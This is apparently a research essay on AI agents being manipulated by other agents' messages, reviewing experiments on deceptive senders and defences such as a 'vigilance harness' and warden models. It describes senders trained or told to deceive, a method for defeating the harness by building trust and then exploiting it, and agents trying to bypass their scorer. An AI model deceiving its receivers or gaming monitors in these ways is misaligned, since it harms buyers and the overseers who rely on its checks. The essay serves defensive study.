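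The effect depended heavily on the sender's model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate by more than 62 points against a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had small or undetectable effects. Twelve of the 23 pairings showed a significant increase and none showed a significant decrease. A language model judged whether the direction had changed, which is a less objective measure than recording a purchase or an approval.

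Although no sensible owner would give an agent such an aim, the agent can pick one up from an outsider through a web page. It can also sincerely defend a bad idea. In either case, its colleague may read much the same arguments. A leaderboard only ranks finished work, so an agent can't use it to judge beforehand which direction is worth pursuing. A wrong choice is also hard to notice later, since nobody sees what the abandoned research would have found.

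Exposure falls sharply when an automatic test can check the decision. Suppose a company's agents are translating an old payroll program into a newer programming language, and the new version has to produce the same payslips as the old one for 10,000 past cases. If one agent talks another into a faulty translation, the test will probably fail and the agents will try again, having wasted only some computing time. The company can let these agents argue freely and act without approval until the program is ready to use.

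The test protects the company only if the agents can't bypass it. OpenAI's agents tried to bypass their scorer in July 2026.

### Clinical advice from several agents

Some clinical agents may already be in use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #175*, quotes a post about UpDoc, a company that had just announced what the post calls the first clinical AI platform cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The platform's agents can adjust medications, order laboratory tests and coordinate care under a physician's oversight. The announcement is not evidence of how well these agents make decisions or how much they rely on one another.

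When several agents advise on one hospital's patients, their interests mostly agree, and honest error is probably a greater danger than deception. One agent might read the scan, another the blood tests and a third the list of medicines. No agent would hold all the evidence, as in the groups Yan and colleagues tested, so an honest misreading of the scan could mislead the others much as a lie did in those groups.

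Deployments that receive messages from outside agents also face conflicts of interest. An insurer's agent may argue for a cheaper drug, and the hospital can't simply refuse to read its messages. Since a wrong dose can do permanent harm, the main protection is the physician's approval, which depends on what the physician is shown. If three agents agree because they all read the same mistaken report, a summary that mentions only their agreement makes the mistake harder to catch.

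### Job applications, papers, grants and shared code

Employers, journals, funders and the maintainers of shared software all judge material from strangers who want their approval. Almost anyone can submit material to an agent that does this screening, and the senders' interests conflict with those of the organisation it screens for. In simulated reviews of data-protection plans, code and research reports, Smith and colleagues found that every model they tested as a sender could move reviewing agents towards approving work that the reviewing agents had grounds to reject.

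Employers usually discover a bad hire within months, but they seldom learn that they rejected a good applicant. Interviews catch some applicants whose CVs oversell them, but can't help an honest applicant who lost an interview place to one of them. If many employers screen with the same model, wording that gets a CV past one employer's screening will get it past the others', and the same honest applicants will lose out repeatedly.

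Papers and grant proposals are harder to check than CVs. An author can spend an afternoon writing a claim that would take a reviewer weeks to reproduce. A journal can retract a bad paper, but other researchers may already have relied on it, and a funder rarely recovers money that a project has spent. Editors and panels can limit the damage by reading the work themselves, but they lose much of that protection if they read only the agent's report. For hiring and for real journals and funders, this assessment is based on reasoning about how the decisions work, not on measurement. It is also uncertain how much employers, journals and funders already leave these decisions to agents.

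Programming agents are in everyday use, but the evidence on agents that decide whether to accept a stranger's code comes from simulations, including the code-merging tasks in *Under the Influence*. Software projects commonly run automatic tests to check that a program does what it should, but code with a security hole can pass all of them. A maintainer can undo a change in seconds, but not on the computers of everyone who has installed the new version. A widely used project that lets an agent accept changes without a person's approval is therefore highly exposed, even if its tests are good.

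### Trading on news

A trading agent that acts on news is exposed in nearly every way. Anyone can publish a story, and someone who has bet against a share gains if a false story lowers its price. The price may move before the agent can check the story, no person can approve each trade in time, and the agent can't reverse a trade at the old price.

Suppose a fund sees bad news about an investment and can either sell at once or spend a minute checking the story first. Compared with checking, selling at once saves 0.5% of the investment if the news is true and loses 3% if it is false. Selling at once therefore pays on average only if fewer than one in seven such stories are false. The fund may know roughly how often an established news agency gets things wrong, but it can't know this for an unfamiliar account.

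Shared errors do extra harm in a market. If many agents sell because of one false story, the price falls. Any agent that treats the fall as independent confirmation of the story will sell more, and its sales give other agents the same false evidence. Limiting the size of each trade helps even when nobody can check the story in time. This argument also rests on the structure of the task. Funds rarely publish how they trade, so outsiders can't easily tell how many already let language models act on news alone.

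### Why persuasive AI has changed so little so far

One objection is that persuasive AI has had little visible effect outside experiments. The best-known experiments are on people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations for a charity.

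Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this ability has not carried over to the real world. He points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology, yet there is no evidence of it working in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder than persuasion in a study. Linch places current AI systems between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined, mainly because their real-world effects seem small. Linch also notes that the donations in the experiment were only fractions of a pound.

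One reason for the gap, given in the subtitle of Tadepalli's essay, is that AI systems "can't make you listen". This is a good explanation for people. Participants in some of the experiments talked with an AI system for 8 to 15 minutes, but a voter at home can close the window. The explanation mostly fails for the purchasing agent, whose job is to read suppliers' offers. It will read a 300-page brochure if its software passes one on, so every supplier gets the attention that a campaign has to work to get from voters.

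Hackenburg and colleagues also found signs that the AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human speed and length. An agent that reads everything lacks some protection that people get from skimming or leaving the conversation, although it can also check more of the claims than a person could.

People with too much to read may even hand their reading to agents. In *AI #156 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, an employment lawyer says that complaints used to be the length of an email and now run to about 30 pages, which she suspects is because of AI. The blogger suggests using AI to condense such complaints to a paragraph and answer questions about the rest. This would save the lawyer time, but an agent would read the complaint first, and she may never see a flaw that it missed.

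Other obstacles to persuasion do carry over to agents. Like a voter who hears from rival parties, a purchasing agent usually hears from several suppliers, who have reason to expose one another's false claims. It may also have a written specification, which leaves less room for a supplier to redefine what the hospital needs.

The absence of visible harm from persuasion is weaker evidence of safety for agents than for voters. Many people study elections closely, but a hospital whose agent read a persuasive offer and paid 8% too much usually has no record of what the agent would have chosen without it. And if agents mostly dealt with people until late 2025, there was little persuasion between agents to observe. The July 2026 incident shows that agents can influence one another with real consequences, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

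A company could test whether suppliers' persuasion harms its agent's purchasing decisions by hiding their sales text from the agent in a random tenth of purchases, leaving only prices and specifications, and comparing how those purchases turn out with the rest. If persuasion does no harm, the agent should do at least as well with the text as without it.

### How the cases compare

The ratings below are judgements about a typical version of each case. Trading on news and accepting strangers' code look the most exposed, followed by large supply contracts.

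| Case | Interests diverge | Anyone can send | Checking is expensive | Hard to reverse | No person approves | Many share one model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on news | High | High | High | High | High | Medium | Reasoning only |
| Accepting strangers' code | High | High | High | High | Medium | High | Simulated |
| Large supply contract | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | Simulated |
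| Reviewing papers or grants | High | High | High | Medium | Low | High | Mostly reasoning |
| Screening job applications | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Reasoning only |
| Everyday shopping | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Partly deployed; tests simulated |
| Arranging a meeting | Medium | Medium | High | Low | High | High | Simulated |
| Choosing research directions, one owner | Low | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Simulated |
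| Clinical advice within one hospital | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | High | One announced product |
| Automatically tested work, one owner | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | High | Reasoning only |

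## Why not make the senders honest instead?

In the three most exposed cases (trading on news, accepting strangers' code and signing large supply contracts), the receiver acts on messages from agents that somebody else owns. If those agents never misled anyone, the hospital could spend much less on checking, and so could every other buyer. The argument for working on the receiver instead has four premises:

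- The receiver's owner does not control other parties' agents.
- The receiver cannot tell from a message whether its sender is honest.
- Competition can reward misleading messages.
- Honest senders also make mistakes.

If all four premises hold, a defence that depends on the sender fails where the receiver needs it most, because the senders who gain most from misleading the receiver have the least reason to adopt it. But some of the premises fail in some deployments, and sender-side measures can help considerably in those.

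### Control over other parties' agents

The hospital can't retrain a supplier's agent or read its instructions. It has some indirect influence, since it can refuse to deal with a supplier or buy through a marketplace that sets rules for sellers. These limits don't apply when one organisation owns all the agents, as in an automated research team, because the owner can train or instruct every sender to be accurate.

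The companies that make the models also have some control. If a company trains its model not to mislead, the change reaches every agent built on that model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, encountered such control when they tried to train an OpenAI model further and OpenAI's service rejected the job because it involved election content. They report no comparable barrier to training a model to sell, and their main experiments used open-weight models, which they could train without anyone's permission.

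A seller doesn't need a large model either. Cheng and You trained a model that is very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training increased the average shift in the receiver's view over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, achieved 1.27. But the 4-billion-parameter sender trained in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* won full acceptance about twice as often as the best of five models without persuasion training. The five included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none was its company's most capable model. So a seller could probably train a persuasive agent on its own computers, where no model company can supervise it.

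### Whether honesty shows in the message

The best test of this premise used human receivers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it.

The first of four studies used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. These effects did not differ significantly in size. An automated fact-checker judged 26.5% of the model's claims false when it promoted a theory and 11.8% when it argued against one. Participants nevertheless rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and did not see it as more biased.

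People did not always prefer the misleading model. Across all four studies, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, they rated it slightly higher when it argued against the theory. In the first study, large changes of mind were also more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. These differences are too small and inconsistent to help anyone identify a dishonest sender from a single conversation.

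AI receivers probably face the same difficulty. The models in *Under the Influence* could often recognise bad advice when asked, but they were judging the options rather than the adviser's honesty. A receiver can do this only when it knows enough to assess the options itself.

Sometimes a sender's bias is easy to see. In the game based on Sobel and Crawford's theory, Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that the models stated the true figure plus their own bias. A supplier's agent that wanted 12 percentage points too much service cover would say 52% when the truth was 40%. With a bias of one point, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.2 points of this formula. A hospital that knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true figure. Asking for honesty hardly helped. About a third of those reports came from senders told to value honest communication, and nearly all of that third must have been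 exaggerated too.

A real supplier's agent may not be so transparent, and the hospital would then need a record of past reports and outcomes to learn the agent's bias. In the experiment, the sender also gained nothing from being vague, because the simulated receiver had already learned to correct for exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness would help the sender. At least some models can be vague. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 how many ranges the theory allows, it named a correct range instead of an exact figure in 65% to 80% of its messages.

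### What competition rewards

El and Zou tested whether competition makes senders less honest. In one task, two agents wrote sales pitches for the same real product, and 20 simulated customers chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the agents on the winning pitches. One of their two training methods also taught the agents to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. In two similar tasks, agents competed for votes and for social media attention. The agents were instructed to stay truthful.

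The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales, which means that customers chose the trained agent's pitch over the untrained agent's 56.3% of the time.

| Task | Gain from training | Reported increase in harmful content | Share of messages affected | Do the gain and the increase come from the same trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive claims up 14.0% | 2.28% to 2.60% | No, the training methods differ |
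| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% | Disinformation: 5.70% to 6.97% | No, the models differ |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, encouragement of harmful behaviour up 16.3% | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% | Yes |

The sales result is weaker than it looks. The increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about 27 deceptive pitches instead of 23 among 1,024 products. The model with this increase won 55.9% of its contests, 5.9 points above an even split. Even if it had won every contest in which it made a deceptive claim, those pitches would explain only about 1.3 of the 5.9 points. Deception seems to have been mostly a by-product of learning to sell, rather than the reason for the extra sales.

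Training increased deceptive sales claims fairly consistently. They rose with both models and both training methods, and again when El and Zou described customers by age, income and education instead of by life story. With that second audience, however, election disinformation did not increase on average. One model's social-media disinformation fell by up to 29% although its engagement rose. The gains in sales probably aren't an artefact of the simulation, since people preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

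Other experiments give clearer evidence that deception benefits the sender. Smith and colleagues found that telling a sender to deceive an overseer raised the sender's approval rate by an average of 31.2 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for telling it to persuade. A company that tried both and cared only about approvals would choose the instruction to deceive.

Senders may also deceive without being told to. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods. Sellers chose their products' quality privately and could advertise poor goods as good ones, and buyers learned the truth only after paying. When bad ratings were the only punishment, sellers misrepresented quality. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes it as a recurring finding that agents in markets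 behave worse once honesty conflicts with profit.

### When competition helps the receiver

Competition can also make biased advisers useful. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each with a reason to favour one company's drugs. Suppose there are three systems, and each values the patient's health but also gains 30 points if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Exactly one system gets the 30 points whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average of the three systems' interests is the patient's health plus a constant 10 points. Switching from a poor choice to the best treatment would raise that average, so at least one system would gain from the switch and has a reason to give the doctor the information that leads to it.

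Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted mixture of the advisers' interests matches the user's, the user can do as well as with an adviser that shares all of the user's aims. The proof assumes that each company commits to how its system will converse, and that the user knows this and draws the right conclusions. In another version, the user tests all the systems, relies on the best one, and does nearly as well as with a fully aligned adviser.

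The result depends on biases that offset one another. Suppliers that each want to sell their own pump may nearly meet this condition. But if they all want the hospital to pay a high price or buy too much service cover, no mixture of their interests matches the hospital's, and adding more suppliers like them does not help.

El and Zou's customers could also choose between competing sellers, yet deceptive claims increased. One likely reason is that those customers saw only the two pitches and couldn't check them. So whether competition rewards honesty depends heavily on how well receivers can check claims. Suppose a false claim earns a supplier $100,000 if the hospital believes it and costs the supplier $50,000 in lost business if the hospital catches it. Lying is then profitable on average if the hospital catches fewer than two in three false claims. If the hospital catches more than that,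 honesty is more profitable, even for a supplier that doesn't value it.

### Honest mistakes

Nearly all honest senders make mistakes. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, the fact-checker still judged 4.0% of its claims false. The average conversation contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory. If the errors were independent, about 39% of conversations would include at least one false claim (1 − 0.96¹²).

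A sender can also mislead without stating anything false, and fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. When the model promoted a theory under the same instruction, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, as in the supplier's list of satisfied hospitals.

Still, honest mistakes are easier to defend against than lies, because nobody chooses them to exploit the receiver's weak points. A liar will falsify a figure the hospital can't check, whereas an honest supplier is just as likely to be wrong about something the hospital can look up, such as a delivery date or the size of a battery.

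### An older form of the argument

Biologists had a similar debate about animals. In *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984), John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued against treating signals as a cooperative exchange of information. A dog draws back its lips before it bites, so other dogs benefit from treating bared teeth as a warning. Once they do, a dog can drive off a rival by baring its teeth with no intention of biting. Natural selection then favours rivals that are harder to bluff. Krebs and Dawkins expected this contest to make signals loud and repetitive where interests conflict. Where both sides gain from being understood, they expected quiet signals that take little energy.

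If responding to a signal usually harmed receivers, they would evolve to ignore it, and senders would have no reason to keep producing it. Communication can therefore survive among dishonest senders, as long as receivers discount what they hear well enough to benefit on average.

Dan Sperber and colleagues applied similar reasoning to people in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). People depend on what others tell them, which exposes them to lies and errors. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental abilities for managing this risk by assessing whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits with what they already know. This vigilance is compatible with trust. Pedestrians on a busy pavement can rely on one another not to collide because they keep watching where the others are going.

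The argument shows why communication needs capable receivers, but it doesn't show that AI agents will become capable on their own. Natural selection worked against gullible animals over many generations, whereas a purchasing agent that overpays usually never finds out and isn't changed by the mistake. Its developer may fix the weakness, but only after someone notices it.

Biology also gives some support to making senders honest. Many animal signals stay honest because they are hard to fake. A small toad can't easily produce a large toad's deep croak, so the receiver benefits without being especially discerning. The equivalent for AI agents would be to make false claims costly for the sender, for example by requiring a seller to put down a deposit that it loses if it lies.

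### The case for honest senders

Costello and colleagues' third study is the best evidence that sender-side measures can work. The ordinary GPT-4o had raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when promoting it. A short instruction to be accurate reduced this to 4.6 points, while the model remained about as effective at arguing against such theories. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

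Their fourth study suggests that a company can build this tendency into a model. The researchers told four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the rest, so belief fell by 14 points. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

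These results don't show that a determined deceiver would have much difficulty. In the third study, the instruction to be accurate came from the same researchers who told the model to promote the theory, and a dishonest supplier would leave it out. In the fourth, a supplier that GPT-5.2 refused could have switched to any of the other three models. But many owners may not want their agents to lie. A supplier that trains an agent only to sell more may get deceptive claims as a by-product, as El and Zou did. A model that resists making such claims could protect both the supplier and its customers from them.

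Sender-side measures also avoid duplicated work. If 500 hospitals each spent $10,000 to check the same claim about a pump, they would spend $5 million in total. If the supplier instead paid $50,000 for an independent test before making the claim, and the hospitals could rely on the result, the same protection would cost 1% as much. The test would also protect small clinics that couldn't afford their own check.

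The most serious objection to relying on receivers is that they can't all defend themselves equally well. Large organisations can buy better models and pay for more checks, so deceptive senders may turn to organisations that can't. In Costello and colleagues' studies, the estimated gap between the effects of the two kinds of conversation was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter. Receivers built on different models also vary. Once receiver-side defences are common, a supplier might argue that a clinic it misled should have used a better agent, shifting the blame to the clinic.

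Weaker receivers are not necessarily harmed. If large hospitals catch and report enough false claims, a supplier that sends the same brochure to everyone has less reason to lie in it, so small clinics benefit too. But a supplier's agent can write a different message for each customer, so it can be honest with the hospitals and lie to the clinics. Receivers that can't protect themselves therefore need rules that bind senders, or a marketplace that checks claims for them.

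### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans selling, deploying or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

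Suppose a supplier's agent invents a test result, and the hospital's purchasing agent orders 400 pumps without asking anyone. The supplier has used an AI system to deceive, and faulty pumps could seriously harm patients. But the ban in Article 5 applies only if the system affects a person's ability to decide, and no person made this decision, so on a plain reading the ban doesn't apply. A court could perhaps treat the purchasing agent's decision as the hospital's own, but nothing in the text requires this.

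The case for applying Article 5 is stronger if a hospital manager approves the order because of the purchasing agent's report. The false result then distorts a person's decision, even though it reached the manager through another machine. Article 5 therefore fits worst where agents act without human approval, which is also where they are more exposed to manipulation. It may also miss smaller losses, since paying 8% too much for pumps might not count as significant harm.

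Ordinary consumer law may fit better. El and Zou based their test for deceptive sales claims on Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". That phrase describes the seller's conduct and doesn't specify who must read the claim, although lawmakers wrote it long before software could buy anything. Both laws work mostly through deterrence and after-the-fact penalties, so they will affect an established supplier more than an anonymous account that disappears after one sale.

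### Where each approach does the work

An owner who controls all the agents should start with sender-side measures, because improving the senders also reduces honest mistakes. In a marketplace, or among suppliers that want repeat business, sender-side measures and receiver-side defences can both work. When the hospital deals with strangers who can choose or train their own models, it has to rely mainly on its own defences.

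Average success rates in *Under the Influence* were 71% without advice, 31% with misleading advice and 91% with helpful advice. These figures give a rough idea of what each approach could add. The table is based on a receiver that can't tell which advisers are honest, and on a hypothetical receiver-side defence that raises success under misleading advice to 51% without making helpful advice less effective.

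| Share of honest advisers | Success with no defence | Success with the receiver-side defence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 50% | 61% | 71% |
| 10% | 37% | 55% |

If half the advisers are honest, a sender-side measure that raises the honest share to 80% improves success by 18 points, while the receiver-side defence improves it by 10. Making more senders honest is better in this example, if somebody can do it. But a large contract may attract mostly dishonest senders, and no hospital can change that alone. If only 10% of advisers are honest, the defence adds 18 points, but the receiver still does 16 points worse than if it had ignored all the advice. The hospital then needs either a much stronger defence or an agent that can fall back on the decision it would have made without advice.

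## How can an agent use advice without trusting the adviser?

An agent can fall back on its own decision only if it made one before reading the advice. The purchasing agent could compare the pumps' specifications and record its choice before it opens any supplier's email. A separate call to the model could then reduce each email to the action it recommends, such as "buy pump C". Another call could judge pump C as though nobody had recommended it.

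An agent that records its own choice before reading the advice has something to compare the advice with. In experiments by Laustsen and colleagues, one model resisted influence far better when it could see its earlier answer. Judging pump C without reading the email protects the agent from padding, repetition and confident phrasing, which swayed the models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

The procedure depends on the agent recognising a good option once someone has pointed it out. Models can often do this. In *Under the Influence*, models usually rated bad suggestions below good ones when asked directly, even though bad advice sharply reduced their success.

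### Three separate queries

The researchers behind *Under the Influence* turned this procedure into software that they call a vigilance harness. Before each action, the harness sends the model three queries in separate contexts:

- The advice query reads the adviser's message and returns the single action it recommends.
- The value query sees that action but not the message, and rates the action from −1 (worst) to +1 (best).
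- The baseline query sees neither the message nor the rating, and returns the action the agent would take on its own.

A short program then combines the answers. It keeps a running trust score for the adviser, λ, between 0 and 1, and a fixed score, τ, for how well the agent does such tasks alone. If the value query returns a rating *v*, the program assigns that rating a likelihood of (1 + *v*)/2 if the adviser is helpful and (1 − *v*)/2 if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is helpful:

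*P* = λ(1 + *v*) / [λ(1 + *v*) + (1 − λ)(1 − *v*)]

The program moves its trust only part of the way towards *P*, and moves it further when the rating is more extreme:

new λ = λ + α|*v*|(*P* − λ)

The step size α was 0.5 in the experiments. If the adviser's action differs from the agent's own choice, the agent follows the adviser only when the new λ is greater than τ.

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses well 70% of the time on its own, so τ is 0.7, and its initial trust in a new adviser is 0.5. The adviser recommends a pump that scores −0.6 on the value query. *P* is then 0.2, and trust falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41, which is below τ, so the agent keeps its own choice.

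If the rating were +0.8 instead, *P* would be 0.9 and trust would rise to 0.66. The agent would still keep its own choice, even though it had just rated the adviser's pump highly. It would follow the adviser's recommendation only after a second suggestion rated +0.8 raised trust to about 0.77.

Many high-stakes decisions leave no time for a second suggestion. From a starting trust of 0.5, one favourable rating raises trust to 0.5 + *v*²/4, which is at most 0.75. An agent with τ at 0.7 therefore follows a stranger's first suggestion only if it rates the suggestion above about 0.89, and an agent with τ at 0.75 or more never follows it. An agent using the harness for a single contract with an unfamiliar supplier would ignore the supplier almost entirely. The hospital could give a supplier with a good record a higher starting score. From 0.6, one rating of +0.8 raises trust to 0.73, which is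 above a τ of 0.7.

### How much the harness recovers

The researchers compared the harness with a plain warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed the recommendation was correct.

| Defence | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Plain warning | 49% | 76% |
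| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness raised success by 36.4 percentage points when advice was misleading and lowered it by 17.2 points when advice was helpful. The warning raised success by 18.1 points with misleading advice and lowered it by 15.6 points with helpful advice. The harness helped all six models against misleading advice, by 27 to 50 points. The warning made almost no difference in code merging (0.8 points), and Grok 4.5 did slightly worse with it.

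The harness also uses more output tokens than the warning, so the researchers suggest the warning may suit expensive models or low-risk tasks. In the Sokoban puzzles, the warning protected the models better than the harness did. The models were worse at recognising bad moves there, and the harness can only be as good as their ratings.

The researchers' claim that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice seems too generous. Good advice raised success by about 20 points without a defence, but with the harness it left the agents only 3 points above their unadvised rate. The harness protected the agents mostly by discarding advice, whether good or bad.

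### How common misleading advice has to be

If a share *m* of the advice is misleading, the harness gains 36.4*m* points and loses 17.2(1 − *m*). It is therefore better than no defence when *m* is above 17.2/(17.2 + 36.4), or about 32%. The same calculation for the warning gives a threshold of about 46%.

These thresholds give equal weight to a missed improvement and a harmful mistake. For the hospital, missing a slightly better pump may do far less harm than buying a faulty one. If a point lost to misleading advice is ten times as bad as a point of missed benefit, the harness breaks even when 17.2/(17.2 + 364), or about 4.5%, of messages are misleading, and the warning breaks even at about 8%. The hospital should then prefer the harness to no defence even if only one message in 20 is misleading.

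But the hospital could also tell its agent to ignore all advice. At equal stakes, the harness does better than ignoring advice only if less than about 39% of the advice is misleading. The warning is never the best of the four options in the table. The harness is the best only when the misleading share is between 32% and 39%, and even then by less than a point. With stakes of ten to one, that range is 4.5% to about 6%.

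These calculations use averages from 24 tasks. A change of two or three points in one of the success rates would move the thresholds considerably. The calculations also assume that senders keep giving the same advice after the hospital installs a defence.

### Judging the suggestion rather than the adviser

A different value of τ might make the harness more useful. In the main tests, the researchers set τ to each model's own success rate on the type of task, but they also tried fixed values. The table gives averages for shopping and code merging, where each task took a single decision. Without a defence, the agents succeeded in 31% of these tasks with misleading advice, 67% with no advice and 95% with helpful advice.

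| Setting of τ | First suggestions that the agent follows | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Those with a rating above zero | 57% | 97% |
| The model's own success rate | Mostly those with a high rating | 65% | 78% |
| 0.8 | None | 67% | 69% |

The second column follows from the formulas if trust starts at 0.5 in each task, and the results fit it well. At 0.8 the agents did about as well as they would have without advice, and at 0.2 the adviser determined every outcome.

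At 0.5, the agent considers only its own rating of the suggestion. This rule did better than no defence with either kind of adviser. It also did better than ignoring advice, unless more than about 73% of the advice was misleading. For one-off decisions, it seems better than making the adviser earn trust first.

Web navigation is a counterexample. With τ at 0.5, the success rate was 46% with misleading advice, 33% with helpful advice and 79% with no advice. The models had rated even the helpful links close to zero on average, so their ratings were unreliable. Before relying on such ratings, the hospital could have its agent rate options from past purchases whose outcomes are known, and check whether the options that turned out well score higher.

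### Evidence in the discarded message

The value query omits the adviser's message, including any evidence it contains. Suppose a competitor's agent sends a genuine recall notice for pump B and recommends pump C. The value query includes only the fact that someone suggests pump C. If the model answering the query has no other information about the recall, it has no new reason to favour pump C, and the hospital may buy the faulty pump.

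This mattered less in the shopping and code-merging tasks, because the agents could see every option. The harness works well when the adviser points out something the receiver could have noticed, but badly when the adviser knows something the receiver doesn't. The hospital could reduce this loss by checking factual claims against a source the sender does not control, such as a regulator's list of recalls, and adding the confirmed claims to the value query.

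### How a sender could get past the harness

A sender that knows how the harness works could build trust on small decisions and exploit it on a large one. Four suggestions in a row rated +0.8 would raise trust from 0.5 to about 0.90. If the sender then makes a harmful suggestion that the value query rates at −0.6, trust falls only to 0.84, which is still above 0.7, so the agent follows a suggestion it has just judged to be bad. A second harmful suggestion with the same rating lowers trust to 0.76, so the agent follows that one too and refuses only the third.

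This weakness comes from the program's last step, which compares the adviser's accumulated trust with the agent's ability and no longer uses the current rating. A developer could fix much of it by adding a rule that the agent never takes a suggestion with a negative rating. As a further precaution, the developer could reset trust before any decision much larger than the earlier ones. Nobody appears to have tested either change.

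A more patient sender could look for bad options that the value query overrates. If the receiver runs on a public model, the sender can test thousands of suggestions on the same model and send only those that score well. Senders already apply what they learn from one receiver to others, so keeping the receiver's model secret would only partly prevent this.

Suppliers can also influence the value query without sending advice, because they write the specification sheets it has to rely on. The harness keeps an adviser's sales pitch out of the value query, but a false claim on a specification sheet affects both the rating and the unadvised decision.

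### A second model that warns the receiver

Another approach lets the receiver read the sender's message but adds a second opinion. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model that watches the conversation. After each of the sender's messages, this warden can send the receiver a private note that explains what looks manipulative and suggests a response. The warden cannot block messages or see the sender's private reasoning, and the receiver still makes the decision.

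In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions while talking with an AI system: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant access, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the system had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Participants made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some might have made that choice anyway, so the first figure probably overstates how often the system changed a decision.

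The reduction was 45 points for the investment and 39 for the files, but only 19 for hiring, which was not statistically significant. The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash model it monitored.

In simulations, language models also played the receivers. Across 14 situations and seven families of models, senders reached their hidden goals in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. The rate was 13.5% when the warden ran on the same weak model as the receiver, not much higher than the 10.8% with a warden as capable as the sender. Apparently, a model that is manipulated when it takes part in a conversation can often recognise the manipulation when its only job is to watch.

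Wardens also worsen decisions when the advice is genuine. When the AI system had no hidden goal, the warden lowered the share of people who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points, and the share of simulated receivers by 14.8. If the stakes are equal, the same calculation used for the harness gives a break-even point of about 20% manipulative senders for people and about 40% for simulated receivers.

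Some of the false alarms show how hard the warden's job is. It treated an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering, and it objected when an honest broker kept recommending the fund with the best expected return. Other false alarms may have been harmless. When the warden discouraged people from giving an honest coding assistant access to a folder, they typically offered the specific files instead.

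The warden's explanation seems to matter. In a further simulation, the senders' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed alert. Telling the receiver to be sceptical, without any warden, worked fairly well, though several of the wardens did better. The simulated receivers followed the warden's notes extremely closely. This is useful when the warden is right, but a receiver that does whatever its warden advises is just trusting the warden instead of the sender.

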